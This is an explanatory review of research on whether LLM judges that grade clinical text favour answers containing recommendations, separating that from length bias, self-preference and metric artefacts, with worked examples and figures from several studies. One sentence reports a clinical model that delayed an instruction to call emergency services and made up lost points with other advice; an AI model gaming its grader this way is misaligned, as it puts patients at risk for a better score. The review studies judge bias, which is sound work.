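# Why LLM judges favour recommendations in clinical text, and what has been tried against it

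## How an LLM judge grades clinical text, and what counts as favouring a recommendation

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text how to write replies to prompts. Clinics and researchers use these models to answer patients' questions, summarise hospital records and draft notes of visits. Clinicians are the natural choice to check what the models write, but checking takes them a long time. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated grading in medicine, describes a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 separate statements from hospital summaries. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, which is an LLM that scores, ranks or approves text that another system wrote.

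LLM judges are suspected of rewarding a clinical text for containing advice, whether or not the advice suits the patient. Testing for this takes care, because good advice deserves credit and several better-known faults can produce the same scores.

### What the judge receives and returns

An LLM judge works from a prompt that usually contains the case (a patient's question, a record or a transcript), the text to be graded and a rubric, which is a set of written criteria with levels or points. Some researchers add a reference, such as an expert's model answer or a clinical guideline. If the prompt omits the case, the judge can check whether the text contains advice, and perhaps whether that advice is medically sound in general, but not whether it is right for this patient.

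In pointwise grading, the judge scores one text on a scale, say 1 to 5 for accuracy. In pairwise grading, it compares two texts about the same case and picks the better one. In pass-or-fail grading, it reports whether a text contains a defined fault or a required item.

Pairwise grading costs more than pointwise grading because ten answers need ten pointwise gradings but 45 pairwise comparisons, or 90 if the researcher shows each pair in both orders. Showing both orders is worth the extra cost, since judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this on general rather than clinical text and found that one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Pairwise verdicts may still be steadier than pointwise ones. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge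 in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, recommend pairwise grading for subjective qualities such as clarity, on the ground that people and models both compare more consistently than they score. However, a pairwise win doesn't show that an answer is safe, because one answer can win when both are dangerous.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) uses a pass-or-fail prompt. The judge receives a response and a guideline, then returns 1 if the response covers the guideline's key content and 0 if it doesn't, with a one-sentence reason. If the guideline warns against an action, a response can also score 1 by not advising that action.

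Other prompts have the judge check only whether the text contains advice. One in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) has the judge answer yes or no to whether the writer gives the patient recommendations for managing at home. The judge in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) returns 1 if a reasonable clinician would conclude that the response recommends a particular next step. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) instructs the judge to record a treatment as recommended even if the judge considers it inappropriate. A judge that answers yes to such a question has detected advice, not shown a preference for it. But if someone adds up the yes answers and treats the total as a measure of quality, the scoring scheme itself favours advice, and a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will reproduce that preference.

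### Recommendation preference and its neighbours

A recommendation is any statement that advises a test, treatment, referral, follow-up or change of behaviour. It is clinically appropriate if clinicians judge it correct and indicated for the patient at that time. A judge has a recommendation preference if it tends to score text higher for containing recommendations, whether or not they are clinically appropriate.

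A little notation makes the definition testable. Take a text x and make a second version, x + r, that differs only by one added recommendation r. The judge's gain is

G(judge) = score(x + r) − score(x),

and the clinicians' gain, G(clinicians), is the same difference in their scores. If both gains are positive, the judge has rewarded useful advice and there is nothing to correct. The preference shows when the judge's gain stays positive, over many texts, although the clinicians' gain is zero or negative.

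Clinical advice is often useful, so a judge can be right to reward it. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) faults several models for telling patients with high blood pressure to restrict sodium without giving a daily limit, such as 5 grams. A judge would be right to give more marks to an answer that included the limit. Some rubrics also include advice as a criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review than the MedJUDGE one, describes a safety rubric that covers advice to consult a professional "when appropriate". To apply that rubric, a judge has to be able to tell when such advice is appropriate.

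Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer text higher when its quality is no better. It is the bias most easily mistaken for a preference for recommendations, because adding a recommendation makes a text longer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists it among judge biases under the name verbosity. Outside medicine, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that when human annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer text 68.7% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tests judges with a fixed string of harmless padding, and a researcher can use the same method to separate length bias from a preference for recommendations. If padding raises a text's score as much as an equally long recommendation does, length explains the gain, and any further gain from the recommendation needs another explanation.

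A simple correlation between score and length would be a weaker check. Li and colleagues propose one in their MedJUDGE framework, where a judge passes if r is below 0.2 on samples of controlled quality. They present this threshold as a starting point that still needs calibration. A judge that added a point for every one-line prescription could pass if the texts varied in length for other reasons.

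Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. Genovese and colleagues describe how G-EVAL, a structured grading method, gave GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores than human-written ones when GPT-4 was the judge, even where human annotators preferred the human text. If the judge's family also wrote more advice than its rivals, the advice-heavy text would win a comparison between models, but the result wouldn't show whether the advice or the family resemblance was responsible. Adding or deleting a recommendation in a single text avoids this problem because the writer stays the same.

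A related fault is harder to remove by editing. Li and colleagues point out that a judge and a writer from the same model family are likely to share gaps in knowledge, so the judge may pass a bad recommendation because it does not recognise the error. The cause is missing knowledge rather than a preference for recommendations, so the judge would be just as likely to pass a wrong diagnosis.

### A sore throat and three answers

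In a constructed case, an adult has had a sore throat, runny nose and cough for three days, and a clinician has established that the cause is a virus. The patient asks what to do.

- The plain answer explains that the illness should clear by itself and lists the signs that should bring the patient back, such as trouble breathing or being unable to swallow fluids.
- The antibiotic answer repeats all of this and adds one sentence advising a week of antibiotics.
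- The diet answer repeats the plain answer and adds a paragraph on eating more vegetables and less salt, all of it correct and none of it to do with the throat.

A clinician would rank the plain answer first, the diet answer second and the antibiotic answer last. The diet paragraph wastes the reader's time and may make the warning signs easier to miss. The antibiotic cannot act on a virus, so it exposes the patient to side effects for no benefit. A judge that favours recommendations would rank the antibiotic and diet answers joint first and the plain answer last, because the plain answer contains fewer recommendations, though it does advise the patient when to return. The invented scores below, on a scale of 1 to 5, include a judge with length bias for comparison.

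| Grader | Plain answer | Diet answer | Antibiotic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge with recommendation preference only | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge with length bias only | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Scores on the diet answer cannot distinguish the two judges, because that answer is longer and also contains more advice. The antibiotic answer adds only one short sentence, which barely changes the length, so a large gain in its score points to the advice. In pairwise grading, the judge that prefers recommendations would pick either the diet or the antibiotic answer over the plain one. With a pass-or-fail question such as "does this answer advise a treatment the patient does not need?", that judge would most likely fail to flag the antibiotic.

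Models sometimes make unnecessary recommendations. In a high blood pressure case in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recommended two blood pressure drugs together with two lipid-lowering drugs, which the patient did not need and the guidelines did not support. A judge has to read the case to tell whether a recommendation is appropriate, since advice to eat less salt, for example, is sound for high blood pressure but irrelevant to a sore throat.

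### Measuring agreement with clinicians

Few studies edit texts in this controlled way. Most have clinicians and an LLM judge grade the same texts, then report how closely the grades match. Whether these studies could reveal a preference for recommendations therefore depends on how they measure agreement.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the clinician's, ignoring direction. In the sore-throat table, the judge with the recommendation preference is off by 1, 1 and 4 points, a mean of 2. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge of medical answers whose error on a scale of 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 with a first prompt to 0.94 with added examples and 0.62 with scoring guidelines. An error of 0.62 is decent, but it doesn't show whether the judge was too generous or too harsh, or on which texts. If 5 answers in 100 contain a bad recommendation, and the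 judge overrates those five by 4 points and scores the rest correctly, the mean absolute error is only 0.2.

For labels such as "faulty" and "sound", the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts on which judge and clinician give the same label. It flatters the judge when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

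where chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Li and colleagues cite a study of simulated discharge conversations with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59; by the formula, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 0.51.

Kappa can drop sharply when faults are rare, even if the graders almost always agree. Some studies therefore report Gwet's AC, a family of coefficients that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high in such data. AC1 is for unordered categories, and AC2 gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. Sensitivity and specificity give separate figures for faulty and sound texts. Sensitivity is the share of texts clinicians call faulty that the judge also calls faulty, and specificity is the share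 of texts clinicians call sound that the judge also calls sound.

The next table shows these for three imaginary judges. Each judge grades the same 100 answers, 10 of which clinicians call faulty because they contain inappropriate advice.

| Judge's behaviour | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0% | 100% |
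| Flags 5 of the 10 faulty answers and 5 of the 90 sound ones | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% | 94% |
| Flags 9 of the 10 faulty answers and 9 of the 90 sound ones | 90% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 90% | 90% |

All three judges agree with the clinicians on 90% of answers, and AC1 ranks the useless judge slightly ahead. Kappa ranks them correctly. Only sensitivity measures what a patient would care about, and it is the first figure to look for when the concern is inappropriate advice. Correlation, another common measure, shows only whether the judge and clinician put texts in a similar order, so a judge that scores every text one point higher than the clinician still correlates perfectly.

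All of these measures treat clinicians' judgments as the standard, but clinicians disagree with each other. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, a judge reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert but only 0.51 with the majority of experts. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests for language models, agreement among clinicians was 0.43 on an intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect. A judge's agreement with clinicians is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the clinicians agree with each other.

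### How common judges are, and how rarely anyone tests them

The two reviews of the field by Li and colleagues overlap somewhat, so their counts cannot be added together. The larger one found 134 healthcare studies that used an LLM judge between January 2023 and February 2026. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134. Decision support was the largest area, with 54 studies, but only 8 of those dealt mainly with treatment, where favouring unneeded advice would probably do the most harm.

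Few studies in either review checked for bias. In the larger review, Li and colleagues count 8 of 134 studies that used "calibration", which includes swapping the order of answers, evening out scores across runs, and testing for a preference for longer or self-generated text. In the MedJUDGE review, Li and colleagues cover 49 studies, of which 42 graded pointwise (a category that includes pass-or-fail labels in this review) and 7 pairwise. Thirteen of the 49 tested for bias in any form, and 8 tested for a named bias. Three tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias. The MedJUDGE review does not list a preference for recommendations among the biases it tabulates, so the absence of this preference from the results is not evidence that judges are free of it.

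Expert review was more common but usually involved few experts. Thirteen of the 49 studies had none, and the median among the other 36 was three. A few studies used far more, such as HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, which involved 262 physicians. In the larger review, median expert agreement was 0.83 in the 13 studies that measured raw agreement, 0.78 in the 10 that used kappa, and 0.69 in the 13 that used correlation. A judge could reach these respectable figures and still miss most inappropriate advice, if such advice is rare in the texts it graded.

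None of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review examined whether the judge had information about the patient's circumstances, or used it properly, when it assessed a recommendation.

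## Dietetics, mental health and clinical text: judges that prefer text offering advice

No clinical study appears to have explicitly reported that LLM judges prefer text that offers recommendations, and no controlled experiment appears to have isolated such a preference by adding or removing advice while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The suspicion that judges have this preference rests mainly on two studies from 2024, only one of them about health, in which researchers analysed the reasons LLM judges gave for their choices.

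### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM judge with registered dietitians and clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 questions for each field. Those for dietetics covered managing disease, dietary preferences, nutrients and allergies, and those for mental health covered topics such as anxiety, depression, suicide and autism. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, answered every question. Ten dietitians and ten psychologists then picked the better answer in each pair for their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The researchers randomised the order of the answers for both the experts and the judge.

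The experts and the judge also answered two narrower questions about each pair, drawn from five categories, such as which answer was more accurate or easier to understand. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an "expert persona" prompt telling it to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist.

| Question | Dietetics, ordinary prompt | Dietetics, persona | Mental health, ordinary prompt | Mental health, persona |
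|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Choosing at random between two answers would match an expert's choice about half the time. The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. On overall quality, the judge agreed with the experts 11 or 12 percentage points less often than they agreed with one another.

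The figures for single categories are uncertain because the fifty narrower questions per field are spread over five categories. That leaves about ten questions for each, so one changed verdict can move a figure by about ten points. The persona's 4-point gain on overall quality amounts to one question in 25. Still, other researchers have found that agreement depends on the criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from LLMs, cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately on each criterion, because a judge that agrees with them about completeness may not agree about whether a treatment is appropriate.

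### What the experts and the judge gave as reasons

The experts and GPT-4 explained each choice in writing, and Szymanski and colleagues sorted the explanations into themes. Accuracy mattered most to the experts. One dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes should have warned of the dangers of the ketogenic diet, which cuts carbohydrates to very low levels. A psychologist wrote "Response A is bad. Like harmful, bad" about an answer that told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such faults, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers without adding outside knowledge.

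On clarity, the experts wanted short, well-organised answers in plain words, while GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as clearer. One psychologist pointed out that too much information could worry a reader who might have obsessive-compulsive disorder.

GPT-4 and the experts both generally favoured answers with actionable or practical steps. Dietitians liked exact foods and nutrient recommendations, and psychologists liked step-by-step strategies. Both groups of experts favoured answers that sent the reader to a professional, and GPT-4 usually agreed with them. One psychologist preferred an answer that told the person to get help and develop a treatment plan over a comprehensive overview of diagnosis and treatment, so a judge that favoured the recommendation would have been right in that case.

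GPT-4 sometimes favoured an answer for its actionable steps even when both answers contained them, which is the observation most relevant to recommendation preference. The presence of steps alone can't explain that choice. The level of detail may have played a part, as Szymanski and colleagues suggest, and one answer may also have had more steps or better ones. Szymanski and colleagues do not count the recommendations in each answer or report how often GPT-4 made such choices.

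Another problem with using these explanations as evidence is that the researchers asked GPT-4 for them after it had made its choice. The explanations therefore had no part in producing the choice, and a language model could offer a plausible reason like "it gives practical steps" for choosing almost any answer to a health question.

The study by Szymanski and colleagues offers decent evidence that GPT-4 praised actionable steps and missed some harmful content. The claim that it rewarded harmful content *because* it was actionable is conjecture. They describe no pair in which the judge chose the worse answer because it gave more advice, and the two answers came from different models, so they differed in length and general quality as well as in advice.

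As a remedy, they propose letting LLM judges eliminate the weakest models from a large field and having experts assess the rest. This would save experts a lot of time, but it would work badly if the judge preferred recommendations, because a model that gave brief answers and withheld unneeded advice might be eliminated before any expert had read its answers. They also suggest training models on the experts' comparisons and explanations, but they did not try this.

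### Twenty judges and the reason they cited most

Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, counted the reasons judges gave, though for advice on personal dilemmas, not clinical text. They had 20 LLMs write advice on 100 interpersonal conflicts, such as a falling-out with a close friend, and then judge the advice in pairs. Each judge had to write a short explanation comparing the two responses before giving its verdict. Asking for the explanation first is better than asking for it afterwards because it can influence the choice, although it still may not reveal what drove that choice.

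The researchers read 50 explanations and listed 38 reasons for preferring a response. GPT-4o then matched 1,000 explanations to the list, finding an average of 4.5 reasons in each. "More actionable" came first, followed by "more comprehensive" and "more detailed". "Less verbose" came ninth, and "more gentle" and "more soft" came last. "More understanding" was slightly less common in explanations that included "more actionable" (a correlation of −0.14).

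Zhao and colleagues note that the result fits their test's focus on action. Every dilemma ended with the question "What should I do in this situation?", which a response without advice doesn't answer. The judges' prompt also listed actionability as one of five themes, alongside authenticity, clarity, empathy and verbosity. The prompt can't explain the whole ranking, though. "More authentic" came only twelfth even though authenticity was also listed, and the second and third reasons match nothing in the prompt except perhaps verbosity. The ranking also doesn't show that judges would look for advice in a text with another purpose, such as a summary of a hospital stay.

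Like the LLM judges, people favoured responses that suggested what to do. In a parallel study, 102 people compared responses from nine of the models and ticked their reasons for preferring one on a form. They cited actionable steps 55.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for emotional intelligence, 52.9% for clarity and 15.9% for brevity. Neither the people nor the LLMs had to establish whether the advice would work, and most of these dilemmas have no equivalent of a clinical guideline to check it against.

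Both studies are old by the standards of the field. Their judges included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger models. A newer judge may be better at spotting bad advice. If so, it could value actionable steps just as much but do less harm, though neither study can show whether this is the case.

### Clinical studies that come close

An LLM judge sometimes favours actionable text only because its rubric rewards it. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to summarise 64,734 hospital admission notes in three ways, and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, to score the summaries. One of the three criteria was "clinical actionability", scored from 1 to 5. The rubric defines this as how well a summary presents urgent or decision-critical information, and includes a guideline on whether the information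 clearly implies the next steps.

That definition does not require a summary to recommend anything. The summarising models were told to use only what the note explicitly documented, so a summary could score well by putting a dangerous allergy or an abnormal finding where a doctor would notice it. Someone who saw only the label "actionability" and the high scores could mistake them for evidence that judges prefer advice.

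Two clinicians compared pairs of summaries for 18 of the notes without knowing which method had produced each summary. For actionability, they preferred the summary written in a single step to the one assembled section by section in 7 of 12 comparisons, and to the most condensed version in 9 of 12. Neither result was statistically significant. The judge put the three methods in the same order as the clinicians, but the agreement is weak because the judge's average score was 3.85 for the single-step summaries and 3.53 for both of the others. The single-step summaries were also the longest, so length could explain their lead.

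Oss Boll and colleagues do not report a preference for recommendations or propose a remedy for one, but they do propose a way to check usefulness without relying on anyone's opinion. They train a model to detect heart failure from the summaries and measure how much accuracy it loses compared with using the full notes. On average, the condensed summaries did worse on this test than the section-by-section ones, although the judge had rated the two equally actionable. A test like this could expose a summary that omits important facts, but it would not catch an unsuitable recommendation added to a summary that keeps them.

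Some LLM judges have been too harsh on clinical text, which fits poorly with the idea that they approve advice too easily. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, an LLM judge and rheumatologists scored treatment suggestions for children with arthritis. The judge gave four cases the lowest score, 1, for safety, factual consistency or both. It lowered safety scores where the text left out dosing and monitoring details. It lowered factual consistency scores where the aid did not step up treatment after a conventional drug had failed, or stayed within one class of biologic drugs when guidelines called for a switch. The rheumatologists raised the same objections in two of the four cases but gave higher scores.

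According to the paper, the judge followed guidelines strictly, whereas the rheumatologists also drew on experience and newer evidence. This explanation is probably right. But in all of these cases the judge objected that the advice left something out or did not go far enough, and a judge that just preferred more advice would object in the same way. Distinguishing the two explanations would require cases in which the guideline recommends holding back.

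*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. On 120 answers from clinical LLMs, the judge called 44% unsafe, while the majority of physicians called only 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every answer the physicians considered unsafe. The percentages imply that there were eight of these, and that the judge also flagged about 45 of the 112 answers the physicians considered safe.

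The researchers then assembled 72 further answers that were more likely to be dangerous, using cases with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. They chose these without looking at the judge's labels. The judge flagged seven of the eight answers that clinicians called unsafe, even though a bias towards recommendations would probably make a judge more lenient towards answers based on too little information.

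However, eight unsafe answers is a small sample, and the task was only to say whether an answer was unsafe. The same judge might still give a confident treatment plan a high mark if asked to rate overall quality. Strictness also varies between judges. A second judge, from Anthropic's Sonnet line, scored 44 answers and correctly passed 98% of the safe ones, but only one answer was unsafe, which is too few to estimate how often it would miss unsafe answers.

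Other comparisons with clinicians do not establish whether LLM judges prefer text offering advice. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o and four medical professionals ranked the outputs of three models, including GPT-4o. The GPT-4o judge was told to consider factual accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness. Its ratings differed significantly from the professionals', which the paper tentatively explains by self-recognition, not a preference for advice.

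*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports the opposite result for answers to patients' questions about surgery, where the judge's classifications were close to those of physicians. It cautions that judges may be less reliable on subjective, contextual or safety-sensitive judgments than on objective ones. Deciding whether a recommendation suits a particular patient usually involves all three. Neither paper reports whether the judge treated texts with more advice differently, but researchers who have both sets of ratings could find out by counting the recommendations in each text.

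### Credit for specific detail

If some LLM judges do prefer text that offers recommendations, the cause may be a more general preference for specific details. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists this "concreteness bias" among the known faults of LLM judges. A judge with this bias rewards details such as numbers, technical terms or citations without checking whether they are true.

Clinical recommendations tend to contain many such details. "Take 500 mg three times a day for a week" gives a dose, a frequency and a duration, whereas "this should clear by itself" gives none of these. The bias would raise the scores of many texts with recommendations even if the judge did not favour advice itself. This would fit the high rank of "more detailed" in the *Language Model Council* count, and the suggestion by Szymanski and colleagues that detail may have decided GPT-4's choice between two answers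 that both offered practical steps. It might also explain the arthritis judge's criticism of missing doses, though doses matter to safety and a careful human could object to their absence too.

False details can sway LLM judges, at least outside medicine. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested the effect of adding fake references to answers and found that invented quotations and book citations strongly influenced most of the judges. This may not apply to details such as an unneeded antibiotic, because a judge can compare a prescription with the patient's symptoms if the case is in its prompt, but may be unable to look up a reference.

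Stronger models still seem to have some biases of this kind. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including length and authority but not a preference for recommendations, by altering texts in ways that should not change the verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a capable general model in its day, remained highly susceptible to several of them.

A researcher could use the sore-throat case to test whether a judge rewards detail or advice. The researcher would add to the plain answer either a vague recommendation, "antibiotics would be worth taking", or a full prescription with a drug, dose and duration. Both are wrong for a viral infection. If only the prescription raises the score, the judge is rewarding detail. If the vague recommendation also raises it, but an equally vague sentence without advice does not, the judge is rewarding the recommendation.

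### Training on what people like

Another possible cause is how developers train the models that serve as judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to train a model towards the kind of response people prefer. If people tend to prefer helpful, detailed responses with clear next steps, the model learns to write them. The conjecture is that the same training also leads the model, when it compares two clinical texts, to pick the one that more closely resembles the responses people preferred.

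Szymanski and colleagues argue a version of this idea, that most leading models were trained on feedback from lay people because experts are expensive, and that LLM judges should therefore agree with lay people more than with experts. To test this, they recruited ten lay users for each field and asked them to choose the better overall answer in each of the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields, compared with 64% and 60% for the experts. When GPT-4 was given the expert persona, its agreement with lay users fell to 76% and its agreement with experts rose by 4 points.

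The paper reports that the difference between lay users and experts was highly significant (p < 0.0001), but this p-value may be too small. Agreement on 20 of 25 questions is not significantly different from agreement on 16, so the test presumably counted every rater's vote separately, and votes on the same 25 questions are not independent. The shifts under the persona again amount to one question each.

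Even if the gap is real, it has a simpler explanation than a preference for advice shared by GPT-4 and lay users. Lay users mostly can't tell that a claim about carbohydrates is wrong or that an answer has jumped to a diagnosis. If GPT-4 missed the same errors, it would agree with lay users rather than the experts, whether or not RLHF had given it a preference for advice. The experts' reasons support this explanation, since they also valued actionable steps but noticed when the content was wrong.

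The link between RLHF and the preference for recommendations is still a reasonable guess, supported by one suggestive result. A direct test would have the same model judge texts that differ only by an added recommendation, before and after training on human preferences. If the preference appeared or grew after training, that would support the link. Szymanski and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they mention that they did not explore how a model's earlier training data affects its judgments.

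If LLM judges do prefer text that offers advice, that preference could spread to models trained on their verdicts. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that such training may amplify judges' biases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a clinical model that delayed a decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and made up the lost points by adding other advice.

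## Medical question answering: separating the effect of length from the effect of advice

Several studies from 2026 measured how much length affects judges' scores for medical answers. Since advice makes an answer longer, their results roughly indicate how large a length effect researchers have to rule out before attributing higher scores to a preference for recommendations.

### The gain from doubling an answer's length

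In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs both write medical answers and judge them. There were two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They answered the Real-POCQi dataset's 620 questions, which practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without the writers' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight.

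The study was mainly about self-preference. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Length mattered about as much. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43) and scored 0.59 rubric points more (0.53 to 0.64).

It's not entirely clear whether the 0.59 points refer to the mean of the five criteria, which runs from 0 to 5, or their sum, which runs from 0 to 25, because Ansari and colleagues use both. The mean seems more likely. The best and worst of the eight models differed by 5.1 places in average rank and by 6.7 points on the sum, or 1.34 on the mean. At that ratio, 1.31 places would correspond to about 0.34 points on the mean or 1.7 on the sum, and 0.59 is proportionally closer to 0.34. The result in places doesn't have this ambiguity.

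Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question from the same judge, and accounted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. A regression of this kind looks like

score = (question and judge) + (writer) + (position) + β × log₂(length),

where β is the gain per doubling. Staying within one question and one judge removes the effect of hard questions that attract long answers, and of judges that score everything generously. The term for the writer matters because Claude Opus 5 came first in 69.3% of judgments. If it also wrote the longest answers, its quality could pass for an effect of length. With that term included, β mostly reflects whether a model does better when it writes more than it usually does.

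The gain was larger in conversations. Ansari and colleagues took 200 scenarios from MedSP1000, a set of teaching cases, and had each model play the clinician while another LLM played the patient. The judges graded the clinician's side after two, four, six and eight turns.

| Text judged | Places gained per doubling | Rubric points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Real-POCQi, single answers | 1.31 | 0.59 |
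| MedSP1000, 2 turns | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| MedSP1000, 4 turns | 2.83 | 1.15 |
| MedSP1000, 6 turns | 3.00 | 1.23 |
| MedSP1000, 8 turns | 2.70 | 1.15 |

These associations don't prove that the judges were biased. A clinician who asks more questions and explains more will produce a longer conversation and may deserve a higher score. The rubric also rewards qualities that take more words, such as completeness and sources that a reader can check. Ansari and colleagues leave open whether added detail, padding or both explain the gain. They had not finished their blinded physician review when they published, so they could not compare how much physicians' scores and the judges' scores rose with length.

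The same results could also reflect a preference for recommendations. The regression has no term for advice, so any credit the judges gave for recommendations, deserved or not, would show up in β.

### Whether clinicians reward length as well

One way to estimate how far a judge over-rewards length is to ask how much clinicians reward it in the same kind of answers.

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians. This appears to be the eleven-criterion comparison that *AI Consilium* cites. Five LLMs and local clinicians wrote answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, and the judges and the six clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on every criterion.

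Williams and colleagues report the effect of length as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a higher rating are multiplied when an answer is one standard deviation longer. The last column below converts this into a probability. If an answer has a 50% chance of reaching some rating, say 4 or above, the column shows the chance for an answer one standard deviation longer.

| Grader | Odds ratio for length | Chance of reaching the rating, up from 50% |
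|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% |

The clinicians' figure barely rose, whereas it should have risen along with the judges' if longer answers were simply better. Most of the preference for longer answers in Gemini, Claude and GPT-OSS therefore looks undeserved, unless the clinicians overlooked merits that those judges detected. GPT-5 showed no excess preference.

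Claude 4.1 Opus's scores were also the closest to the clinicians', matching them on four of the eleven criteria. GPT-5 gave much lower scores than the clinicians overall, although length affected its scores in the same way as theirs. A developer who chose the judge with the best overall agreement would therefore have chosen one with a large length bias.

All five judges had instructions not to let length affect their scores. Williams and colleagues didn't run the judges without that instruction, so it may have helped somewhat, but length clearly still affected the scores of three judges.

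One criterion was whether an answer included irrelevant content. Every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient on it, but there was no such pattern on the criterion for omitted information. Williams and colleagues conclude that the models are more lenient about extra content than missing content. A judge like this would probably accept the diet paragraph in the sore-throat example. It might also accept an unneeded prescription, though the study doesn't separate recommendations from other irrelevant content.

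The contrast between LLMs and people is sharper in *The Unreliable Judges*, a 2026 preprint by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that compared six LLMs with 71 human experts. The LLMs' scores correlated with text length and lexical diversity (the variety of words in a text), while the experts' scores correlated with neither.

Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues also shuffled the answers so that each was paired with a question it didn't answer. Long answers still scored high, but short answers that had scored high no longer did. This is better evidence of bias than a correlation, because completeness can't justify a high score for an answer to a different question.

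The shuffled answers would also be useful for studying advice. Each is paired with the wrong patient, so most of its recommendations are inappropriate. If the long answers contained more recommendations, the judges may have been rewarding advice as well as length. A researcher with the shuffled texts could check this by comparing how the judges rated answers of similar length with many or few recommendations.

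Studies disagree on whether LLM judges favour length more than people do. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with those of native speakers of ten Indian languages, and a quarter of the questions concerned health. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 picked it about 60% of the time, and the native speakers picked it slightly more often. However, they were lay raters and may have had little besides length and fluency to go on when judging a medical claim.

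*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large audit of judges outside medicine, found a length bias below 0.011 across the judges it tested, while two of them had a position bias above 0.10. All of its length results come from one pairwise rubric. The clinical studies that found larger effects had judges score answers on scales or rank eight at a time, so the format may account for part of the difference. A new judge may or may not have a length bias, so it needs to be tested on the rubric it will use.

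### Probing and steering the judge's hidden states

*The Unreliable Judges* also looked for the cause of the bias inside the model. As an LLM reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small model that uses those numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether an answer is long. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about length, but not that the judge uses this information to choose a score.

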